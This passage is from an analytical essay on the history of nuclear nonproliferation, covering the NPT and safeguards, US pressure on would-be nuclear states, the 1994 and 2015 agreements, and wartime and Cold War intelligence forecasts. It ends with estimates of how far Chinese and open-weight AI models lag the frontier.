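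Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the change with a game-theoretic model and archival evidence. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduces their article and its critics. France and China showed that allies with the bomb become harder to manage, so each superpower became more willing to make sacrifices to restrain others. Each also wanted the other to do the same, because it would be worse off if it restrained its own friends while its rival armed others. Most countries would voluntarily forgo the bomb if they expected their neighbours to, so the superpowers had to coerce only a few.

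The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, doubts that unruly allies were the main cause. He thinks that once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, sharing weapons with allies became too dangerous for Washington. He also thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, not China.

The negotiations fit Nuti's second point. NATO's plans for nuclear sharing were the main obstacle to a treaty, according to *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007). Between 1964 and 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union worked out an understanding that left existing NATO arrangements alone and denied West Germany a bomb of its own. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes this as the often overlooked agreement that made the treaty possible. The Soviet Union therefore got what it most wanted in Europe, and the United States gave up only its plans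 for a fleet.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating even when relations were otherwise poor. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, both put pressure on South Africa, and no test followed. South Africa later built six bombs but never tested one openly.

### The treaty and its inspectors

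The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested before 1967. Those five promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help anyone to make them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The other members promise not to acquire the bomb and to accept inspections by the IAEA, and in return they may have civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent.

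Under a standard agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. They aim to notice in good time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

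This method can catch a government that diverts declared material, but is much worse at finding undeclared plants. Iraq was a member of the treaty throughout its secret programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. It applies only to countries that have accepted it, about 140 according to Robichaud in Asterisk. He also points out that a member may legally build enrichment and reprocessing plants, and so come very close to a bomb without breaking its promise.

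Diplomats often describe the NPT as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and disarmament. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, writes that newer research has undermined this account by showing how much pressure the United States applied to friends and enemies. Six of today's nine nuclear states also had the bomb before the treaty came into force, and three of the other four countries that ever built one never joined it while they were doing so. (The exception is North Korea.)

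The treaty still helps countries that would prefer to do without the bomb. They need to know that their neighbours are not building one, and inspections give them some evidence. Regional treaties helped in the same way, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined theirs. But the evidence has to show that other states are complying. Kaplow (2014) finds in data on violations of the nuclear rules that a poor record of compliance makes other states less likely to comply.

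Civilian nuclear technology has also turned out to be less dangerous than many people feared. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or get the bomb. Such programmes attract monitoring, and their suppliers can cut them off, both of which proved important in East Asia.

### South Korea and Taiwan

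In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw one of its two army divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme at about the same time and later arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India's test in 1974, American officials examined such sales more closely. They warned Park that the plant would put loans for his power reactors at risk, and eventually the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

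Some research continued. President Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops revived South Korean interest in a bomb. He suspended the plan two years later. Park's successor shut down the last of the research in the early 1980s.

Taiwan began its programme in the years after China's first nuclear test. It had a Canadian research reactor of the kind that made the plutonium for India's device, and it tried to buy reprocessing equipment abroad. In September 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not do any reprocessing. The next year Taiwan dismantled a reprocessing laboratory at American insistence.

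Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed work on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The deputy director of their institute, Chang Hsien-yi, was informing the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. The United States had already ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so it had less protection to withdraw than in South Korea. But Taiwan still bought American weapons and got roughly half its electricity from reactors that needed American cooperation.

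The same threats would be harder to make today. South Korea is now a rich democracy, and *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) argues that coercing a fellow liberal state violates the principles behind American leadership and leads other allies to hedge against Washington. When South Korean politicians began talking openly about a bomb in 2023, President Biden offered Seoul a larger part in American nuclear planning, and Seoul restated its commitment to the NPT. Debs and Monteiro's rule predicts this outcome for an ally that has grown strong.

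### Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

Israel began building its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help, and in 1960 the Eisenhower administration realised what it was. In 1963 Kennedy warned the Israeli prime minister that American support could be in serious jeopardy if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Israel then allowed American scientists to visit regularly, but they never found the underground plant that separated the plutonium. Israel had its first weapons by 1967.

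Kennedy had little support to withdraw from Israel, because France was its main arms supplier until 1967 and it was strong enough to fight its neighbours without American troops. By the time Israel came to depend on American aircraft, it already had the bomb. In 1968 Pentagon officials tried to make the sale of Phantom jets conditional on Israel's signing the NPT, but Johnson overruled them.

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1972, after India had defeated Pakistan and helped East Pakistan break away. Debs and Monteiro quote him as saying in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. He had already begun the programme, so this was partly a request for those arms, but it fits their view that an unreliable ally makes a state want a bomb.

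The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment work. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to the nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Aid resumed on a large scale in 1981. In 1985 Congress made it conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1990. The list that Debs and Monteiro use dates Pakistan's bomb to 1990.

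North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 at Soviet urging but didn't let inspectors check its declared plants until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The United States had no alliance, aid or significant trade to withdraw. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and China didn't want to risk the collapse of a neighbour. Miller and Narang (2018) point out in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* that, under most theories of proliferation, such a poor, badly governed and threatened state had little chance of getting the bomb.

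The table compares the cases.

| State | Programme when serious American pressure began | Dependence on the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | Interest, but no weapons plant | Very high | No bomb |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Research under way, reprocessing plant on order | Very high | No bomb |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 | Reactor running, small-scale reprocessing work | High | No bomb |
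| Israel, 1960–69 | Reactor under construction | Low until the late 1960s | Bomb by 1967 |
| Pakistan, 1979 | Enrichment plant under construction | Moderate, but Washington soon needed Pakistan | Bomb by about 1990 |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Reactor and reprocessing plant running | Almost none | Test in 2006 |

How much a state depended on the United States fits the results better than how far its programme had advanced. American pressure on Israel began before its reactor was running and failed, while pressure on Taiwan in 1988 succeeded although its reactor had run for some fifteen years. Six cases can't prove much, and the balance of dependence can change quickly. Between December 1979 and January 1980, the United States came to depend on Pakistan, though Pakistan was no less dependent than before.

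The Pakistani case also bears on how much Washington cared about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that this has been a separate aim of American strategy since 1945, and that it explains treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats of attack that look unconnected. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, worries that Gavin includes so many policies that it is hard to say what would not count. Nuti objects that Washington put the Cold War first when the two conflicted.

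Gavin's argument is stronger for what happened after prevention failed. Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz found that American officials then tried to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from testing or announcing their weapons. In 1969 President Nixon reached an understanding with Israel that it would do neither.

### Threats that work before a programme starts

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting weapons programmes, an effect that is missed if one counts only the countries that were sanctioned. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing equipment outside the rules. From then on, a government that depended on the United States could expect sanctions if it started a weapons programme, so it didn't start one. Only governments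 with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

Miller tested this statistically on countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Both had started their programmes before the threat of sanctions was credible, which explains why they could begin and then give in. The same may be true of West Germany, which had little reason in the 1950s to expect such pressure. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

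The threat of sanctions must also come with a believable promise that they will end if the country complies. Miller (2019) thinks that American conduct towards Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran has weakened that promise. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. Miller recommends faster and more useful sanctions relief, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes.

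### The stage at which a bargain is easiest

A government can also use an unfinished programme to seek concessions from other states. Many states stop once they can make fissile material, and Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that some of them do so to bargain. Japan hinted that it might build a bomb in the 1960s while it sought the return of Okinawa from American rule. In 1975 the CIA predicted that more countries would use their programmes this way.

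A state that uses its nuclear programme to win concessions must convince others that it might build a bomb, and also that it won't if they meet its demands. If it has no way to make fissile material, the threat isn't credible. A large enrichment industry makes the threat frightening, but also makes the promise hard to trust, because the state could break it within weeks. To prove its good faith, the state would then have to dismantle expensive plants and admit more inspectors, and by that time many of its officials and scientists have careers that depend on the programme. Volpe concludes that a deal is easiest when a state first acquires enrichment or reprocessing.

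He studied North Korea, Japan and Iran through archives and interviews. North Korea was more willing to make a strong promise in 1994 than in 2007, after it had tested a bomb. Iran was able to bargain later in its programme, but only by accepting serious harm to itself.

Miller and Volpe describe different kinds of bargaining, which is why they seem to recommend different moments to act. Before a programme starts, a threat may be enough, and if it works, the country making it doesn't have to concede anything. Once enrichment or reprocessing begins, the other government has something to bargain with. A protector that misses the earlier moment can still get a deal, but it has to offer concessions in return.

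### The bargains of 1994 and 2015

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The CIA thought North Korea might already have separated enough for one or two. After a crisis that nearly led to war, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States and its partners promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

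The agreement lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, with equipment from the Khan network, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and said in 2003 that it had reprocessed all the rods.

The Iran agreement of July 2015 came after international sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, down from about 10,000. Iran also filled the core of an unfinished reactor that would have produced plutonium with concrete, and accepted much closer inspection. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

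Rough arithmetic shows how these limits lengthened breakout time, which is

t = W / C

where W is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb and C is the work the centrifuges can do in a year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, or SWU. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's basic centrifuge does a little under one SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,500, and t is a little over a year. The permitted stock of partly enriched uranium would have shortened this slightly, to about a year.

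The stock matters so much because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes about two thirds of the work needed for a bomb, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 99 percent. With a large stock at 60 percent, W falls to well under 100 SWU, and a plant like Iran's could finish the enrichment in days.

| | Before the agreement | While it held | After it failed |
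|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | A few months | Still a few months | North Korea separated the plutonium in about half a year and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran agreement, 2015–2018 | Two to three months | About a year | One or two weeks by 2023, and probably under a week by the spring of 2025 |

Making the material into a weapon would take months longer, or perhaps more than a year.

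The Agreed Framework stopped North Korea from adding to its plutonium for eight years. Two unfinished reactors, which together could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, fell into ruin. The agreement delayed North Korea's first bomb and made its later arsenal much smaller than it could have been, but it barely lengthened the country's breakout time because the fuel rods stayed there.

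President Trump took the United States out of the Iran agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021. Trump's supporters argued that the main limits would have expired in ten to fifteen years anyway, leaving Iran free to build a large enrichment industry. That is a fair objection to calling the agreement prevention, but a weaker argument for ending it early, since Iran then reached the position his supporters feared several years sooner. In September 2025, after the first Israeli and American attacks, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the agreement to bring back UN sanctions.

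### Whether most states ever wanted the bomb

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that very few leaders want to build a bomb, and that those who do combine intense fear of an enemy with unusual confidence in their own nation. If he is right, most countries did not need to be restrained, and advocates of pressure are wrong to assume that many more would otherwise have built a bomb.

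In later work Hymans argued that many of the states that did try to build the bomb failed because of bad management. He counted seven full weapons programmes that began before 1970, and all of them succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about seventeen years. He blamed rulers who bullied their scientists, promoted loyal followers and demanded quick results, as governments with weak institutions tend to do.

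Libya fits this description well, and Kemp's account of its centrifuge programme is consistent with it. North Korea doesn't, since its government has most of the faults on Hymans's list but has still built a hydrogen bomb. The break at 1970 is hard to interpret, because the NPT came into force that year and export controls and sanctions followed within a decade. Programmes may have slowed because of bad management, outside pressure or both. Volpe adds that some of the delay was deliberate, because governments used unfinished programmes to bargain.

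Other scholars emphasize domestic politics and norms. Etel Solingen argues that governments that rely on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would isolate them, while inward-looking governments are more likely to want it. Debs and Monteiro reply that her argument doesn't explain why inward-looking Egypt and Libya failed to get the bomb when Pakistan and North Korea succeeded. Solingen's explanation also overlaps with Miller's, because a government that relies on trade has the most to lose from sanctions.

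It is very hard to choose between these explanations by counting programmes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that twenty governments could build a bomb and the United States threatens them all with sanctions.

| | If the threat deters most of them | If most never wanted a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Would start with no threat | 20 | 5 |
| Start despite the threat | 5 | 5 |
| Stop after sanctions | 1 | 1 |
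| Success rate that an observer sees | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Programmes that pressure really prevented or stopped | 16 | 1 |

An observer sees only the second, third and fourth rows, which are the same in both columns, so they can't tell the columns apart. One way to address this is Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976, which shows that the number of new programmes fell once the threat of sanctions became credible. But more countries joined the NPT in those years, and export controls tightened, so he can't attribute the whole fall to sanctions.

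Records of what leaders said in private are better evidence, and those for South Korea and Taiwan show that both governments wanted a bomb and stopped because of American pressure. The evidence is so clear because both had already started work on one. A leader deterred from the outset by the threat of such pressure may never have discussed a bomb in a recorded meeting.

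## Whether governments could tell how much time they had

Pressure on an undecided government works only if someone notices in time that it is considering a bomb. Air strikes, bans and secrecy also depend on knowing how far a rival has progressed, because a government that misjudges this will act too early or too late. The United States overestimated Germany's progress in 1942 and underestimated the Soviet Union's for most of the next seven years.

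### The race with Germany

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German project, so he assumed that its scientists knew as much as his own. This was a sensible precaution, but it also helped his case for a bigger American effort.

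The German army was already giving up the project. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union in trouble, it had orders to stop any research that would not produce results in time for the war. It handed the uranium work to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb in the time available. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as decisive, while *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a biographical essay, says it only confirmed the army's earlier decision.

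Historians disagree about what the Germans had given up. According to Walker, the American and German projects had achieved similar results until that summer. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that Germany never started a bomb programme. They point to an army review of February 1942, which drew on 140 secret reports. The review praised plutonium as an explosive but recorded no research on it, and contained almost nothing on how a bomb would work. The whole wartime project cost about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

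Walker's comparison holds for the reactor experiments, which Popp and colleagues agree ran roughly in parallel until mid-1942, but not for the bomb, because nobody in Germany had produced anything like Frisch and Peierls's calculation. On both accounts, though, after the summer of 1942 Germany had no programme large enough to produce a bomb.

British intelligence had reached the same conclusion by the end of 1943. It could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for him to be working on a secret bomb, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Rudolf Peierls had also found German physics journals reassuring, because famous physicists kept publishing in them, while famous names had disappeared from American journals. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in the German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed.

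Groves did not accept the British conclusion. He answered in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that Germany might still have enough raw material. That November his intelligence mission in Europe, Alsos, searched captured papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after Allied troops had seized the German scientists and their uranium.

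His caution was reasonable, because a mistake could have led to a German bomb on London. But his caution also meant that almost nothing short of victory could have persuaded him that the race was over.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to stop Hitler from using a bomb unopposed. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he asked to go home because it had become clear that Germany had abandoned its own project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

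In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls why other scientists who shared his doubts stayed. Most often, they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

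They had little chance to hear Rotblat's argument. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They conceded that the file was worthless but still made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The project had also become too big to stop easily, and Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 its cost and momentum had ruled out abandoning it.

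### Whether the false race brought the bomb forward

Haydn Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risks at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that the mistaken belief in a race brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American national income in its most expensive year, a share that would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Belfield doubts the government would have tried so hard without scientists who feared Hitler. A bomb in the mid-1950s would have arrived after Stalin's death, when international control might have had a better chance.

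The dates weaken this argument. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, before the German army had given up its own. Even perfect intelligence could not have shown that there was no race until 1942, when the Americans were already moving from research to factories. Belfield gets the full decade only if Allied scientists had not feared Germany from 1939 onwards, which is a much larger change to the past than changing one decision. Germany did have a uranium project then, and had started early.

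The British work also suggests that the bomb didn't depend entirely on a belief in German progress. Frisch and Peierls were afraid of Hitler too, but it was their physics that persuaded governments. The MAUD report of July 1941 said that a bomb could be ready in about two years, and *The Manhattan Project* says this helped turn the American effort around. The report gave officials who read it a reason to want a bomb whatever Germany was doing.

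Other countries would probably have built an atomic bomb fairly soon after the war. Britain decided to make its own in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, although it had learned a great deal from the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had run a small project since 1943. Without Hiroshima, both would have had less reason to hurry, but physicists in several countries would have been building reactors to generate electricity, and those reactors also make plutonium.

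A delay of several years is therefore plausible, and a decade looks like the most that was possible. It is also uncertain who would have built the bomb first. Belfield's hope for better terms depends on the bomb arriving after March 1953 and on its first owner being willing to share control of it.

### The missile gap

American officials imagined another race in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, from a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Senator John Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap".

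Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but he had decided in 1958 not to build many of the first type, which was expensive and slow to fuel. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because American spy planes had found no large missile force, but the flights were secret and had covered only part of the country. Satellites then photographed much more of it. In September 1961, American intelligence lowered its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was apparently four, while the United States had about forty missiles.

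Belfield thinks this false alarm brought the build-up of missiles forward by about five years. This estimate is more plausible for the number of missiles than for their invention. The United States had given its first long-range missile, Atlas, high priority in the mid-1950s, before Sputnik, so it would have had such missiles anyway. Because of the alarm, it ordered more of them sooner, and it kept the orders after the alarm ended. The United States later installed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the mid-1960s.

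Ordinary bargaining between the armed services and Congress explains part of that number. But the government made several of the main decisions after September 1961, when it had little reason to hurry.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Americans made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet bomb, expecting it to take longer than it did. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects the forecasts that officials and scientists made between 1945 and 1949, including three from Groves. In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power starting without any particular ideas would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that it would take fifteen to twenty years in complete secrecy, and more likely twenty.

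Many physicists expected a shorter delay. Szilard told Congress that it might take six years. In a 1946 essay, "How Close Is the Danger?", Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, both veterans of the wartime work, considered the uranium, talent and industry a country would need and estimated about five years. The table also includes estimates from Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the British government.

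| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's group | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 | Up to about a year early |
| Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 | About two years late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 | Almost two years early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | About two years late |
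| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to four years late |
| Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 17 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 to September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost four years late |

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts learned more. They first expected it between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave Truman mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was even "remotely possible". In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) finds the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September, three weeks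 after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

### Which assumptions failed

American analysts' worst assumption was that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, which they based on prewar geological surveys. They also knew that the Trust controlled the Congo's rich ore, and in 1948 they assumed that export controls had left Soviet laboratories short of equipment. Both measures hampered the Soviet project, but the analysts treated them as if they had nearly stopped it.

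Evidence against this arrived in December 1946. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed that some of the calcium was going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

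The analysts calculated that so much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they wrote that this amount pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they believed the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, too little for reactors of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly rather than that their uranium estimate was too low. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they were used to hard data and distrusted reports from secret sources.

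The same paper contained a much better forecast, which the analysts offered as the worst case. If the Soviet Union had only a very small reactor but then moved as fast as the Manhattan Project had, it could have a bomb by January 1950. The first Soviet test took place four months before that, in August 1949.

The people who misjudged Soviet industry were mainly those who knew how large the American factories had been. Groves thought a country ruined by war could not build anything similar while also feeding and housing its people. Gordin points out that Stalin was prepared to let civilians go without and to strip factories from eastern Europe. As Groves had expected, shortages of ore and equipment slowed the Soviet project more than physics did, so some physicists came closer to the right date partly because they paid less attention to industry.

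The forecasts also left out spying. Groves knew more than most about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project but seems not to have allowed for it. In July 1950 the CIA's analysts still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying, although a British court had convicted Klaus Fuchs that March.

Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait. Groves, one of the few people who knew how much ore the Trust controlled, fits this pattern. But Bush and Conant knew nearly as much, and they had allowed only four years when they warned Stimson in 1944. Forecasts may have depended less on access to secrets than on which secret the forecaster thought important.

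The errors persisted partly because the questions were vague. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning enough bombs for a war, and most forecasters didn't say which they meant. People who had said "five years" in 1945 could therefore say it again in 1947 and 1949. The forecasters' agreement looked reassuring, but their reasons often had little in common.

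### Why Germany was easier to judge

The United States was good at atomic intelligence in 1944 but then did badly against the Soviet Union. *The Principal Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis (Houghton, 2013), attributes this to American decisions after the war, rather than to impenetrable Soviet secrecy, the usual explanation. During the war, Groves had controlled the collection of intelligence, its analysis and its delivery to decision-makers. The government then broke up this organisation and was slow to replace it, because officials thought they had years to spare. Poor intelligence led to more reassuring forecasts, so officials saw no urgent need to improve it.

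Steury's count supports this, since none of the about 80 estimates that the CIA's estimates office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Even so, Germany was easier to investigate, because Allied armies could enter its laboratories, whereas the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

The two judgements also differed because Germany and the Soviet Union had different reputations. Compton assumed that Germany's brilliant physicists must lead to a bomb programme, while Groves assumed that a Soviet programme could not succeed soon because the country's industry was weak. Neither man had much evidence about what the rival government had decided.

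A more accurate forecast might not have saved the talks on international control, because Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington expected, but it could have given American officials more time to think about what would follow. Instead, they had to make several major decisions within a few months of the news of the Soviet test. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and in April his advisers completed NSC 68, a paper calling for an enormous increase in military spending.

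### Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. By the end of 1975 seven countries had them, counting Israel and India.

Kennedy was describing what might happen if prevention failed, so the low number doesn't prove him wrong. The fear he expressed helped produce the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which may have kept the number down. But the treaties can't account for the whole difference, because many of the countries on official lists had little desire for a bomb in the first place.

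In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts made since 1945 and found that the bomb had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. He blamed alarmism and a habit of paying more attention to what countries could build than to what they wanted. Groves had made a different mistake when he doubted the ability of the Soviet government, which was determined to succeed.

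*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines American estimates of individual weapons programmes and finds that overestimates were more common than underestimates. American intelligence made both errors about Iraq. It missed much of the country's programme before 1991, and in 2002 it described a revived programme that did not exist. The earlier surprise probably made analysts more willing to believe the later claim, which the Bush administration used to justify an invasion.

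The inflated forecast made China's bomb look more urgent to Kennedy than it was. Officials feared that one new nuclear state would quickly lead to many others, which strengthened the case for attacking China's plants in 1963. But India took ten years to follow China, and Japan never did, so governments that wanted to influence undecided states had far more time than they thought.

### Collingridge's dilemma

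In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is new, governments can control it fairly easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and industries depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive.

The gas centrifuge fits this description best. The American government saw little promise in the machine, so it began keeping its design secret only after European laboratories had their own.

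The Manhattan Project and the missile build-up fit only the second half. Both became hard to stop once thousands of people were working on them. But their supporters knew from the start that the weapons were terrible. They lacked accurate information about a rival, which comes more from spies and satellites than from studying the technology.

The Soviet bomb doesn't fit either. The harm was clear after Hiroshima, four years before the Soviet test, but control was already impossible.

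The bomb's spread to more states became easier to control as the superpowers stopped helping their allies and began to work together against new programmes.

Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and keeping decisions easy to correct. The American government did something like this in September 1947, when it ordered the air force to build a network for detecting foreign nuclear tests, although its analysts thought the first foreign test was years away. By Burr's account, the network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Its first 111 alerts turned out to have natural causes, such as earthquakes, and the 112th came from the first Soviet test, which Stalin had hoped to keep secret.

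## How long a lead in AI lasts

The United States had to infer the first Soviet bomb from radioactive dust collected by its aircraft. People can usually measure how far one AI developer trails another by testing both companies' models, because most developers sell access to theirs and some give them away. These estimates are accurate to within several months, far better than most forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

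Estimates of a lead in AI need careful reading, because a rival can match a company's model and still be behind the company. A Chinese company might match today's best American model in seven months and still be seven months behind, since the Americans will have built better ones by then. If today's model already helps criminals break into computer networks, governments need to know how soon others can run an equally good one. But if a government wants to stay ahead, it needs to know how far its rivals are behind the newest model.

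A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given date, have all been American since 2023. It estimates that Chinese models have lagged behind them by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14.

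### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones using an index that combines scores on many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the frontier. On average, that date was four months earlier. Their earlier estimate of this gap, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

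The researchers defined "level" generously. They recalculated the index from resampled test scores and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

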